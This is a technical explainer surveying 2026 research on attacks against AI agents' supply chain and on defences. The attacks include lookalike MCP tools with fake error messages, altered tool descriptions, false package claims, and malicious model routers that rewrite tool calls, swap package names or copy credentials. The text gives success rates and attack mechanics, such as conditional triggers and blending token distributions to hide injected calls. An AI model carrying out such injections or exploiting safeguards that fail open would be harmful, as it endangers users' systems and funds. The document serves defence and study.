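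A lookalike succeeds when the agent reaches the wrong server or picks the wrong tool. A stranger might publish a server under Harbour Print's name, or persuade the owner to connect an unrelated server with a tool called get_invoice_v1. This is ordinary impersonation, and source authentication can stop it if the client has the intended operator's identity to check against.

The correct server can change a tool's definition after the owner has approved it. Suppose the owner reads and approves the description of get_invoice in May. In June the server returns the same name with a new description, which includes an instruction to attach the latest bank statement to every query. MCP allows a tool list to change over time. A server that supports change notices should send one to subscribed clients, but the notice indicates only that the list has changed, and a malicious server can fail to send it.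 MCP's tool definition has no field for a version number or a signature, so the client has to keep its own copy of what the owner approved. The list may also depend on the caller's credentials, so an auditor and Mill Lane Books could receive different descriptions from the same server.

A hostile publisher can change what a tool does without changing anything the client can check. Harbour Print's new owner, for example, might keep the name, the description and the signing key but alter the program behind the tool so that it copies every query to a competitor.

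### How often lookalikes succeeded

Zhang and colleagues tested ten models against hostile tools. They took 304 working tools from a popular MCP platform, altered copies of them to make 405 hostile ones, and ran both kinds through MCP in 2,000 test cases. For the name-collision attack, they gave a hostile tool the name of a genuine one plus a suffix such as "_v1". Choosing the lookalike did no damage by itself, so the researchers had it return a fake error message with a harmful instruction, presented as necessary to get the result. The attack counted as a success only if the agent chose the lookalike and then followed the instruction. They also tested fake errors without a lookalike name, and tool results made to look as if they came from the user.

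| Model | Lookalike name plus fake error | Fake error alone | Tool result posing as the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 35.00% | 66.55% | 68.62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.50% | 17.05% | 42.95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.25% | 27.21% | 63.93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.00% | 19.02% | 35.08% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.00% | 65.90% | 46.89% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.00% | 64.92% | 91.80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13.75% | 85.25% | 65.57% |
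| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.50% | 19.02% | 7.54% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6.25% | 25.86% | 34.14% |
| GPT-5 | 0.00% | 1.31% | 0.33% |
| Average | 14.62% | 39.21% | 45.69% |

The lookalike attack had the lowest average success rate of the twelve attacks in the benchmark. Some models probably resisted it because they usually chose the genuine tool. DeepSeek-V3.1, for instance, obeyed most fake errors but rarely fell for the combined attack. GPT-5's rate of zero is harder to interpret because the model almost never obeyed a fake error, whichever tool produced it.

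Another pair of tests suggests that GPT-5 did choose hostile tools. The researchers described a hostile tool as the best in the world. When the tool returned a fake error, the attack on GPT-5 succeeded in 1.25 per cent of cases. When it instead asked for unnecessary information, such as the name of the model in use, GPT-5 supplied the information in 86.25 per cent. The description evidently worked on GPT-5 even though the fake error rarely did, so GPT-5's zero is no evidence that it can recognise a lookalike. Across all ten models, a boastful description followed by a fake error succeeded in 30.38 per cent of cases, about twice the rate for a similar name, so an impostor may gain more from boasting than from imitating a name.

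Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable because they are better at using tools and following instructions. GPT-5 is a clear exception in the table above. The models are at least a year old, so their rates are a poor guide to those of current models. As a defence, the researchers tried a classifier trained to spot risky tool use. It reduced the average success rate of all twelve attacks from 40.35 to 28.69 per cent, but also reduced the share of user tasks completed from 56.50 to 48.91 per cent.

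### Swapped labels on sub-agents

An agent can also misjudge the other agents it supervises. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, studied orchestrators, agents that assign work to sub-agents and decide whose answer to act on. In each task, the orchestrator had three sub-agents that served the user and one with a private, risky goal, such as following the instructions in a poisoned file. The orchestrator saw a label for each sub-agent, which could show its model, its tier (frontier or cheaper) or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's own model family. The researchers could change a label without changing the model behind it. They collected 27,826 valid runs from 16 systems, each combining one of eight orchestrator models with one of three agent programs.

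The orchestrator obtained the risky sub-agent's answer in 25.9 per cent of tasks when the family labels were correct and in 74.6 per cent when they were reversed. The effect was smaller at later stages. The risky answer determined what the agents did in 18.1 per cent of tasks with correct labels and 25.3 per cent with reversed ones.

Part of this increase may come from the mix of models rather than the labels. Mao and colleagues wrote 63 tasks for each scenario. Seven kinds of label, three risky goals and three rules on how many sub-agents to consult already make 63 combinations, which leaves no room to test every label with each of the four mixes of models. In the paper's worked examples, the mix changes along with the label. The large increase is still good evidence that labels matter.

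On average, orchestrators also still acted on the risky answer in 72.0 per cent of the cases where another sub-agent contradicted it. GPT-5.6-Sol, under the agent program OpenCode, did so in 48.6 per cent of such cases and Kimi-K2.6 in all of them. The paper lists 760 runs in which the risky sub-agent kept its authority after a contradiction, which is a small share of all runs.

Mao and colleagues then tried three defences with one orchestrator model, Minimax-M3. They hid the labels, attested them (kept them and proved them genuine), or required a check before the agents changed anything. The table shows the harm left at the end of the runs, with higher scores being worse.

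| Agent program | No defence | Labels hidden | Labels attested | Check before action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Attestation increased the final harm under all three programs, though only by a tiny amount under OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues explain that proof of identity made the label more credible. The orchestrator had been wrongly treating the brand as evidence of good advice. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements and was the most consistent defence overall, but it slightly increased the final harm under two of the programs.

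These results are not an argument against signatures, because ordinary code still has to verify which agent it is connecting to. That code could check a signed card, make the connection, and leave the brand out of the text that the orchestrator reads.

### What each remedy stops

A client can pin a tool definition by storing a hash of the text that the owner approved and comparing it with the hash of the definition in each new list. If the hashes differ, the client disables the tool until the owner has read the new version. Mill Lane Books would catch June's request for bank statements this way. Pinning does not help if the owner approved a lookalike. If the server program runs on Mill Lane Books' own computer, the owner can also pin the program itself, which blocks automatic updates to a hostile version. A remote server's program can change without the client detecting it.

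A signed tool definition shows that it came from the holder of a particular key. If the client already knows Harbour Print's key, it can use the signature to detect a lookalike. The signature also reveals edits by anyone who lacks that key. It remains valid if Harbour Print itself writes and signs a harmful description, so signing works best with pinning. Signed agent cards offer the same protection for remote agents, with the same limits.

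A registry, or public catalogue of servers, can tie each name to a publisher's account and refuse duplicates. To stop near-duplicates and harmful updates, it has to review each entry and each change. A listing alone is weak evidence that a server is trustworthy, since Zhang and colleagues assume that attackers can publish their servers through third-party platforms. The registry can remove a hostile publisher once somebody discovers it, but this protects only later users.

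| Remedy | Lookalike | Changed definition | Publisher turned hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned definition | No, if the owner approved the lookalike | Yes | Only if the definition changes |
| Pinned program version | No, if the owner installed the lookalike | Yes, if the definition is part of the program | Delays a hostile update to a local server |
| Signed definition or agent card | Yes, if the client knows whose key to expect | Only if the change was not the publisher's own | No |
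| Registry | Exact duplicates; near-duplicates only with review | Only if it reviews changes | Only after discovery |

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, hosts drafts that address parts of this problem. One covers discovering MCP servers through domain-name records and a server manifest. It has sections on signing the manifest, checking that the server's address belongs to the right domain, and setting an expiry date. Signatures and domain checks would make it harder to pass off a lookalike server as the real one, and an expiry date would limit the reuse of an old manifest.

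The IETF Internet-Draft *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026) proposes a new format for A2A cards that reveals different details to different readers. It criticises A2A implementations for not verifying an agent's identity cryptographically. That criticism is fair for implementations that ignore signatures, but A2A 1.0 provides a way to sign cards. The draft was due to expire on 1 September 2026. Internet-Drafts are working documents, so neither proposal is binding yet.

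None of this stops a publisher that turns hostile without changing its tool definitions. The MCP specification recommends that clients show users what they will send to a tool and ask them to confirm sensitive operations. Users can then notice a request for a bank statement that the task does not require, but they cannot see whether a tool misuses data it legitimately needs. The owner's best protection is to give each tool server as little data and as few permissions as possible.

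### A verified publisher with no standing

A publisher can also mislead an agent with a false description, without hiding its identity or changing its behaviour. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) examines agents that choose between software packages. In one test case, a package called poolwarden competed with connreef, which had a more recent release and 69 times as many weekly downloads. Poolwarden's publisher added a sentence to the package's description, falsely claiming that poolwarden was connreef's maintained successor and that connreef had been frozen. The agent chose poolwarden and gave the description as its reason.

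The description contained no hidden instruction, and the publisher was entitled to edit it. The attack succeeded in all 72 test cases without a digital signature and in 69 of 72 with a valid one. 36 of the 72 replies cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. The attack also succeeded in all 72 cases when each description was presented as a statement by its publisher.

What the publisher lacks, in the terms of Louck and colleagues, is standing, meaning the right to make a claim about a particular subject. They define the check as follows:

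admissible(s, u, p, v) is true if s = u or s ∈ authority(p), and false otherwise

Here s is the verified speaker, u is the subject of the claim, p is the property it concerns and v is the value it asserts. The set authority(p) holds the parties that the platform allows to make claims about p for anyone's product, which might include the platform itself. For the poolwarden sentence, s is poolwarden, u is connreef, p is the state of maintenance and v is "frozen". The check rejects the sentence because poolwarden is neither the subject nor a member of authority(p). The check doesn't use v, so nobody has to find out whether connreef is really frozen.

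The comparison is simple, but a program must first work out whom a sentence in ordinary prose is about. Louck and colleagues used a language model separate from the agent under attack to do this. It flagged all 72 attack descriptions and 6 of 645 natural pairs of competing entries. Removing each flagged sentence and letting the agent choose again stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had previously succeeded and changed none of 348 honest selections. An attacker who knew about the check could often word a claim to get past it, but the reworded claims changed only 6 of 348 decisions.

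The effect of the original attack varies widely between models. When the agent had to call an installation tool, GPT-5.5 picked the attacker's package in none of 72 cases, while Claude Opus 5 picked it in 43. Across thirteen other agents, the attack succeeded in 50.7 per cent of decisions, and removing the flagged sentences reduced this to 10.3 per cent.

The same rule could apply to tool descriptions and agent cards. Harbour Print's server would be allowed to describe its own get_invoice tool, but not to announce that another printer's tool has been withdrawn. The rule still allows a publisher to lie about its own product. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that the rule would miss ToolHijacker, a published attack in which planted text promotes the attacker's own tool. It would also accept a signed description in which a hostile Harbour Print promised never to share a customer's queries.

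## Routers that rewrite a model's replies

A router relays every request and reply between the agent program and the model provider. While a dishonest tool server can feed a model false information, a router can replace the model's own decisions. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a router can read the user's prompts, tool definitions and results, any credentials in the traffic, and the tool calls that the provider returns.

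### Why people use a router

An agent that works with models from several providers normally needs an account, a key and a message format for each. With a router, it needs only one of each. The owner sets the agent program to send its requests to the router's web address, and the router chooses a provider, converts each request to that provider's format and forwards it. If one provider fails, the router can switch to another.

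People also use routers because some are cheaper, resell access in regions where a provider restricts it, or offer more convenient ways to pay. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 such services, also known as relays, and one charged half the official price for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Companies also run their own routers, often with the open-source program LiteLLM. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, put its downloads from one software library at more than 240 million.

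### Two valid connections and one changed appointment

Once the owner has entered a router's address, the TLS check succeeds because the router is the server the agent program is meant to reach. TLS protects each connection separately, and the router forwards traffic to the provider over a second connection, on which the provider treats the router as its customer. The agent program can verify that a reply came from the router, but it has nothing from the provider to compare the reply with. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports that no provider enforces cryptographic integrity between the client and the model.

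Suppose the owner of Mill Lane Books asks the agent to book a call with Harbour Print for ten o'clock on Tuesday. The model produces the right tool call, but a router changes one field.

| Part of the tool call | As the model produced it | As it reached the agent program |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | create_event | create_event |
| Title | Call Harbour Print | Call Harbour Print |
| Day | Tuesday | Tuesday |
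| Start | 10:00 | 11:00 |

The altered tool call is in the right format, names a real tool and gives a reasonable time, so the agent program creates the event at 11:00. The calendar tool's confirmation goes back to the model through the same router, along with the agent program's copy of the tool call, and the router can change the time in both back to 10:00. The model then has no sign that anything went wrong, and its closing message confirms the event for 10:00. The owner will find the mistake only by opening the calendar.

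The same trick would change an account number in a payment call, or a command that a coding agent runs on its owner's computer.

Liu and colleagues identify two main attacks by a malicious router. In payload injection, the router rewrites a tool call, as in the example. In secret exfiltration, it copies passwords and keys from the traffic. If it forwards the traffic unchanged, the client cannot detect the copying.

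*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post that works through the paper's full text, describes two variants of payload injection that are harder to catch. A router can change a software package's name in an install command to a misspelling the attacker has registered, so the agent installs the attacker's package. Because that package comes from the usual public catalogue, a rule that checks only the download site will allow it. A router can also leave replies unchanged until a condition is met, such as a certain number of requests or a particular keyword, tool or time of day.

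### What 428 routers did

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 routers from Taobao and Xianyu, two Chinese marketplaces, and from shops hosted by Shopify. They also collected 400 free routers from public communities.

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* tested each router by opening an account with it and running a coding agent through it in a sandbox, on tasks that made the agent run commands, install packages and handle files. The study executed every returned tool call while the sandbox recorded network connections, file changes and unusual processes. A separate analysis agent then sorted the suspicious runs into harmless rewriting, possible malice and confirmed malice. A router counted as injecting code only if it had changed a tool call into a command or package under an attacker's control.

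The researchers also let some of their own secrets pass through the routers. These included Amazon Web Services (AWS) login keys, which they monitored for later use, and the private key to a wallet holding a small amount of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Injected it only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
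| Used a planted AWS key | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The rate was higher among paid routers (one in 28) than free ones (eight in 400), but a single paid case can't support a comparison. It does show that paying for a router doesn't guarantee safety. The loss from the wallet was under 50 dollars.

More routers probably collected AWS keys than the 17 that used them, because a router that stored a key and never used it would have left no trace. However, the router that the researchers signed up with may not have been the one that stole the key, since it may have forwarded the request through another router.

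Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes the two routers that attacked only under certain conditions. One changed tool calls only after 50 requests. The other targeted sessions in which the agent ran commands without asking the user, and *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* adds that it did so only for projects written in Rust or Go. A buyer who tested either router with ten requests would have found nothing wrong. Other routers in the sample may have had conditions that the tests never met, so nine is the minimum number of injectors among these 428 routers.

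Most of the study's sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free routers used one of two open-source templates. The study also left out enterprise services and invitation-only routers. Its results are therefore not an estimate for routers in general.

### How an honest router becomes part of the attack

A customer's traffic may pass through more routers than the one they chose. In an example from the study, a developer buys access from a reseller on Taobao, who gets it from an aggregator. The aggregator uses the commercial router OpenRouter, which contacts the company hosting the model. All four can read and change the traffic, but the developer has entered only the reseller's address and can't see the rest of the chain. An honest reseller can therefore pass on replies that a supplier has altered without knowing it.

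Liu and colleagues ran two experiments to see how this happens. In one, they leaked their own OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where people share access to models. Strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4, and the traffic included more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The provider's logs did not always show whether a router operator, an unrelated person or a longer chain of relays had used the key. Someone who leaks a key this way can read other people's work but could not change a reply, because they are not on the path between the user and the provider.

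In the other experiment, the researchers set up decoy relays with security flaws or weak passwords on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, according to Help Net Security, and outsiders later built them into working relay paths. About two billion tokens passed through the decoys in 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or computers, exposing 99 credentials. A real attacker in this position could have changed replies as well as read them. All 440 sessions gave the relay a way to run commands on the user's machine, and in 401 of them the agent was running commands without approval.

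Honest operators can also lose control of their software. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM that collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Help Net Security reports that they used dependency confusion, which means getting an installer to fetch the attacker's package instead of the intended one, but *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* traces the attack to a stolen publishing credential.

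A company that runs its own router doesn't have to rely on an outside operator, but the router still holds all the company's provider keys. Until LiteLLM's developers fixed the flaw in August 2026, anyone with a valid login could make the router send those keys to an address of their choosing by putting the address in a field of their request. This made the router a confused deputy, a program that can be tricked into using access that the user doesn't have.

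### Twenty relays and no confirmed injection

Wu and colleagues found no malicious injection. They sent their 20 relays ordinary requests for code and help with software installation, up to 50 per model at each relay, and repeated the exercise 11 to 18 days later. Automatic filters searched the replies for misspelt package names, unexpected web addresses, dangerous commands and encoded text. They flagged 91 of the 3,332 replies, and the researchers judged all of them harmless after reading them in context.

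For zero cases in 3,332 replies, the usual statistical formula gives an upper limit of 0.09 per cent on the injection rate, with 95 per cent confidence. The formula assumes that the replies are independent, but replies from the same relay are not, because a single honest operator makes all of them harmless. The limit also covers only injections that the filters and reviewers could recognise in these requests.

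However, some relays returned tool calls even when the request included a setting that forbids them. In the first round, four relays returned 30 such calls, 24 of them from a single relay. The official services returned none, and none appeared in the second round. The calls were harmless because they named a dummy tool that the researchers had declared but never meant to use, and nobody executed them. A relay may have altered the request or the reply, or mistranslated one of them between formats, or the model may have ignored the setting. Whatever the cause, an agent program could not have safely relied on the setting to prevent actions.

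Some relays also showed signs of changing requests. For one short question, the official service counted 36 input tokens, while three relays reported about 4,400. Those relays may have added a hidden block of instructions to every request, or they may have reported a false count. Seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the ten others had at least one model whose answers to test questions differed measurably from the official model's. The relay might have substituted a cheaper model or changed the instructions or settings, and the client can't tell which.

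The absence of injections does not contradict the earlier study. Wu and colleagues included only relays with an English interface, public prices and payment by credit card or PayPal, which excluded much of the market that Liu and colleagues had sampled. They also sent standalone requests that contained no secrets and led to no actions, so their test could not have detected a router that rewrites only the tool calls of a working agent.

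Of the known triggers, this study might have activated a relay that waited for 50 requests, because the researchers scheduled 135 test questions for each model in addition to the 50 requests for code. It would not have activated a relay that waited for an agent working without approval on a Rust project.

Even with identical methods, 20 relays are too few to settle much. If 9 in every 428 routers inject code, the chance that a random sample of 20 contains no injector is

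(1 − 9/428)²⁰ ≈ 0.65

or about 65 per cent. Taking only the paid routers, with their rate of 1 in 28, the chance is still 48 per cent. In the other direction, finding no injector in a random sample of 20 would be compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with as many as 14 per cent of all routers injecting code. Neither sample was random, so these figures show only how little the difference between the two results means. Wu and colleagues themselves advise against pooling the rates.

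### What coding agents do with a manipulated reply

Both studies concern what routers deliver, while Fu and colleagues examined how four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) respond to it. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls, 100 each for running hostile code, introducing bugs, stealing private data and tampering with software packages. They recorded the agents' normal work on three real bug reports and replayed it with one malicious call inserted at a random point. Because the provider's replies came from a recording, any difference in the agent's behaviour was due to the insertion.

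A reply r consists of an explanation t and a list of tool calls a, or r = ⟨t, a⟩. The router in the experiment added a malicious call m in four ways, each harder to notice than the one before:

1. It replaced the entire reply with the malicious call, giving ⟨nothing, m⟩.
2. It kept the reply and appended the call, giving ⟨t, a followed by m⟩. The explanation does not mention the extra action.
3. It inserted the call and had a language model rewrite the explanation to match, so that the text and the actions agree.
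4. It generated a new reply token by token. Each token came from a mixture of two probability distributions, with a weight of 0.75 on the model's output when instructed to include the malicious call and 0.25 on its output for the ordinary task. The result has no visible join, but the router needs the model's full token probabilities to produce it.

No agent blocked any malicious calls when it ran in its most autonomous mode. Each combination of agent and method covered 1,200 runs, 400 calls in each of three tasks. Changing the model behind Claude Code made no difference. This is to be expected, because a model's training to refuse harmful requests cannot help if the router adds the harmful call after the model has finished its reply.

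The more restricted modes offered no better protection. In Claude Code's planning mode, the agent is supposed only to read. Fu and colleagues found that this restriction was an instruction in the model's prompt, so it didn't stop a call that the router injected. Other modes have a second model review risky actions, but the review requests went through the same router, which could tamper with them.

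The paper does not explain why Claude Code's acceptEdits mode also blocked nothing, although its name suggests that it automatically approves file edits, not shell commands, which made up 277 of the 400 calls. The uniform result therefore needs independent replication, preferably with more than three tasks and more than one run of each combination.

The study left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions one by one, so it doesn't measure how much human approval would help. A person might well stop a command that downloads and runs an unknown script in the middle of a bug fix, but would probably approve a package name with two letters swapped or an appointment at eleven. On the decoy relays, 91 per cent of the Codex sessions ran without approval, which suggests that many users of cheap access have given up even this limited check.

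The owner may not notice anything afterwards either. The crudest of the four methods reduced the share of tasks that Claude Code completed by 0.91 to 7.28 percentage points, depending on the model, so an owner who checks only that the bug is gone will usually find nothing wrong.

### A gate, a screen and a log

Liu and colleagues evaluated three defences that the client can install without help from the provider. A gate blocks commands that fetch files or install packages unless the site or package is on a list the owner has approved. Anomaly screening scores each tool call on features such as risky shell patterns or unusually random text, and flags suspicious calls. An append-only log, in which nobody can alter earlier entries, records each request and reply with a hash of the original bytes. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports the results, which all come from artificial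 samples that the researchers generated with scripts.

| Defence | Rewritten commands | Misspelt packages | Conditional attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Append-only log | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | None |

The gate scored 100 per cent only against an attacker who did not try to get around it. It failed in every sample when the attacker hosted the malicious file on an approved site, or first planted a script that a harmless-looking command would run later. The paper is also inconsistent about what the gate checks. One part describes only a list of sites, but the version that scored 100 per cent also had a list of packages. Without the package list, the misspelt package would get through.

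Fu and colleagues tested a similar list of approved sites and packages on Claude Code and got much worse results, as the table shows. They also tested four language models as reviewers, connecting to them directly so that the router could not interfere. The last column gives the share of blocked calls that were harmless, across all four injection methods. It is not comparable with the false-alarm rate in the table above, which is the share of harmless commands that were flagged.

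| Check | Malicious calls blocked, reply replaced | Malicious calls blocked, reply regenerated | Harmless share of blocked calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list | 34.9% | 30.8% | 29.7–43.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 39.8% | 21.1–25.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1% | 39.1% | 9.0–14.3% |
| Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9% | 44.4% | 41.0–53.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0% | 50.8% | 14.9–20.4% |

The list did so much worse here mainly because of the choice of attacks. The artificial samples in the earlier study all involved a download or an installation, which is what the gate inspects, but many of the 400 calls did not. For instance, a call that writes a subtly faulty file into the project names no site or package, so the list has nothing to check. The lower figures are therefore a better guide to how well a gate works against an attacker who uses varied methods, while the higher ones show how well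 it does at checking downloads and installations.

The reviewers did better than the list in most cases but missed at least a third of the malicious calls. All four blocked fewer calls when the router had regenerated the reply to make the call look natural than when it had simply replaced the reply. None examined calls that edited an existing file, because Claude Code's procedure did not submit them for review.

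Screening would also produce mostly false alarms in everyday use if rewritten commands are rare. If one tool call in a thousand is a rewritten command, a screen with a false-alarm rate of 6.7 per cent would flag about 67 harmless calls in every thousand, and only about one alarm in 76 would be real. People soon stop reading alarms like that. When adjusted to a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the screen caught 43.5 per cent of the rewritten commands and almost none of the misspelt packages.

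A gate also has to block calls when it fails. Claude Code lets owners attach a hook, a program that checks each tool call before the call runs. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* points out that if the hook crashes or times out, Claude Code does not treat this as a refusal, and in a session without approvals the call runs. The hook therefore has to explicitly refuse any call it cannot interpret. A wrong file path in the settings can disable the hook without warning, so the owner should also check that it runs.

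After an incident, the owner can use the log to identify which sessions went through a suspect router and which credentials were in them, but the log doesn't prevent attacks. It takes little storage, at about 1.26 kilobytes per entry. The owner should remove the secrets from it and store it where the router can't reach it. The log records replies as they arrived, so it can't show what the provider originally sent.

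For Mill Lane Books, a gate on the payment tool would be more useful than one on downloads. Ordinary code on the publisher's own computer could compare the account number in each payment call with the one on file for Harbour Print and stop the payment if they differ. The router cannot defeat this check by rewriting the model's explanation, because the code never reads it. The amount is harder to protect. If the invoice reached the agent without passing through the router, the code can compare the amount in the payment call with the 4,200 euros in the original file. For an appointment that appears only in the owner's request and the model's reply, the code has nothing to compare against unless it keeps the owner's words and asks the owner to confirm the result.

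None of these defences prevents a router from copying secrets. Signing the provider's replies would not prevent it either, because the request contains the secrets. Running the router in hardware that its operator cannot inspect might prevent copying. Until such routers are common, the owner can connect directly to the provider where possible and keep credentials out of the model's context. Any credential that has passed through a doubtful router needs replacing, even if nobody appears to have used it.

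## Proposals to sign or attest a model's replies

An agent program can detect a router's changes to a reply only if it has something from the model provider to compare the reply with. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a standard form for that evidence. AEX, short for Attestation Extension, adds one field to the provider's reply and leaves the rest of the format unchanged. The field holds a signed statement that a particular reply belongs to a particular request.

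### What AEX signs

Requests and replies usually travel as JSON, a text format made of named fields. AEX first puts the JSON into a standard form, as A2A does with signed agent cards, and then hashes it. The hash serves as a commitment to that exact content. The procedure has five steps:

1. The agent program asks for an attestation, supplies a nonce and keeps a copy of its request.
2. The issuer, meaning whoever will sign, computes the request commitment, r = SHA-256(binding rule ‖ bound fields ‖ nonce).
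3. The issuer computes the output commitment, o = SHA-256(reply without its attestation field).
4. The issuer signs r and o together with its private key and attaches the result to the reply.
5. The agent program recomputes r from its own copy of the request and o from the reply it received. It accepts the reply only if both match and the signature is valid.

(The formulas leave out a fixed label that AEX puts in front of each input so that one kind of hash cannot pass for another.)

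The client chooses the binding rule in step 2. The rule can bind the whole request, everything except certain fields, or only certain fields. An exception is useful when a company's gateway adds a tracking number to every request, but a router can change an excepted field without detection. If the client binds only certain fields, the commitment also records which of them were absent, so a router that adds a list of tools to a request that had none would change r if the client had named that field. The router can't loosen the rule, because the rule is part of the hash.

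Issuers publish their public keys on their own websites, and the client must decide which issuers to trust. AEX allows a gateway to be the issuer. If the router is the only issuer, the signature shows only that the reply is the one the router sent, so protection against the router requires a signature from the provider.

### An honest change and a forbidden one

Some routers alter messages for good reasons, and AEX lets them do so openly. Suppose Mill Lane Books uses a router run by its IT supplier, and its agent program trusts signatures from both the supplier and the model provider. The owner asks for a call with Harbour Print at ten o'clock on Tuesday.

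1. The router replaces an outdated setting in the request with its current name. It signs a receipt that links the original commitment, r, to the commitment for the changed request, e.
2. The model calls the calendar tool with a start time of 10:00. The provider streams this reply in pieces and signs a commitment, S, to the complete stream.
3. The router joins the pieces into a single reply with the commitment D. It signs a second receipt, which links S to D and gives the kind of change a label such as "buffer-and-collapse/v1".
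4. The router signs a final attestation that contains the provider's signed statement and both receipts.
5. The agent program recomputes r and D, verifies every signature and confirms that the receipts join up, from r to e and from S to D. It then creates the event at 10:00.

Suppose the traffic between the router and the publisher also passes through a reseller that the agent program does not trust. The reseller wants the call to take place at 11:00.

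| What the reseller does | What the agent program finds |
|---|---|
| Changes the time in the reply and leaves the attestation alone | The commitment it computes from the reply is not D |
| Changes the reply and signs it with its own key | The signer is not a trusted issuer |
| Changes the time in the owner's request on its way out | The signed request commitment does not match its own copy |
| Changes the reply and removes the attestation | No attestation |

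The first three attempts fail. The fourth succeeds unless the agent program itself rejects every reply that has no attestation. The program can mark attestation as required, so that an honest service reports an error instead of returning an unsigned reply, but a dishonest reseller can ignore this requirement.

The supplier's router is harder to guard against because the agent program trusts it. The router could change 10:00 to 11:00 while joining the pieces, sign the same receipt with the same innocuous label, and pass every check, because the agent program never sees the original stream and verifies only that the signed links connect. Guan acknowledges that AEX does not show that a permitted change is correct or reasonable. The receipt does identify who made the change, so it could be evidence against the supplier if the provider had kept the original stream.

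A cautious publisher would therefore accept no changed replies. It could still permit a simple, documented change to a request, because the agent program can make the same change to its own copy and compare the result with e.

### Replies that arrive in pieces

Providers often stream replies, and a separate signature on each piece would not reveal that a router had dropped one. AEX links the pieces instead. With Cᵢ as the piece in position i, the issuer computes

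chain₀ = SHA-256(r ‖ e)

Hᵢ = SHA-256(i ‖ Cᵢ)

chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)

and the last value in the chain is the output commitment. If no router has changed the request, e equals r. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so deleting, adding or swapping a piece changes the final result.

The last piece of a stream must carry the final attestation so that the client can detect when someone has cut the stream short. If the model cancels Wednesday's call and then books Tuesday's, a router that stops the stream between the two leaves Mill Lane Books with no appointment, even though every piece that arrived was genuine.

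*The Proxy Knows Too Much* objects that a check at the end of the stream comes too late if the agent has already acted on an early tool call. AEX partly addresses this with checkpoints, which are signatures on everything up to a certain piece of the stream. Checkpoints work only if no router has joined, split or edited the pieces. Otherwise, the client can't verify anything until the stream ends. In either case, the agent program can hold each tool call until a signature that covers it arrives.

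### A router that hides plain text from its operator

AEX still lets the router read everything. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes a router called AEGIS that removes this ability and requires nothing from the provider. AEGIS handles plain text in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operator is not meant to read or change. Logins, billing and the choice of provider account stay on the operator's ordinary system.

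The client has to know which program is running in the TEE, so AEGIS identifies the program by its measurement, a hash of the exact program image that the hardware has loaded. Before first use, the client reads the published source code, builds the program from it and records the measurement. The operator must also enter each release in a public log, which makes it hard to show different versions to different customers.

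At the start of a session, a small program on the client's computer sends the TEE a nonce. The TEE returns a document, signed under the hardware platform's root key, that contains the nonce, the measurement and a hash of the TEE's TLS certificate. The program sends the request only if all three are correct. Without the certificate hash, an operator could show a genuine document from a TEE while receiving the client's traffic on another machine.

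Inside the TEE, the relay forwards the request and reply unchanged. It takes the provider's address from a list built into the measured program, so the operator can choose an entry on the list but cannot add one. In the paper's tests, replays of the known router attacks, from rewritten tool calls to copied secrets, succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS.

These results depend on someone reading the code competently. AEGIS keeps the code to 851 lines so that a customer's coding agent can review it. In a pilot with ten planted faults, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. The paper rightly presents this as a calibration exercise, since finding faults chosen by the designers is weak evidence that an agent would find a backdoor written to escape notice.

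AEGIS also cannot offer one convenience of a router, converting between providers' formats, because it relays everything unchanged. It protects replies only as far as the address on the list. The tests with real services used OpenAI, Google's Gemini and OpenRouter, which is itself a router. If OpenRouter altered a reply, AEGIS would deliver the altered version. The paper suggests that a later version could require the same proof from the next router.

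### A receipt for the route

A router can also deliver an unaltered reply from the wrong provider. To address this, Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, have the client write a contract that lists the provider, model, account and address the router may try first, the alternatives it may use after particular failures, the maximum number of attempts and the prices. A program in a trusted execution environment (TEE) contacts only services that both the client's contract and the operator's own policy allow.

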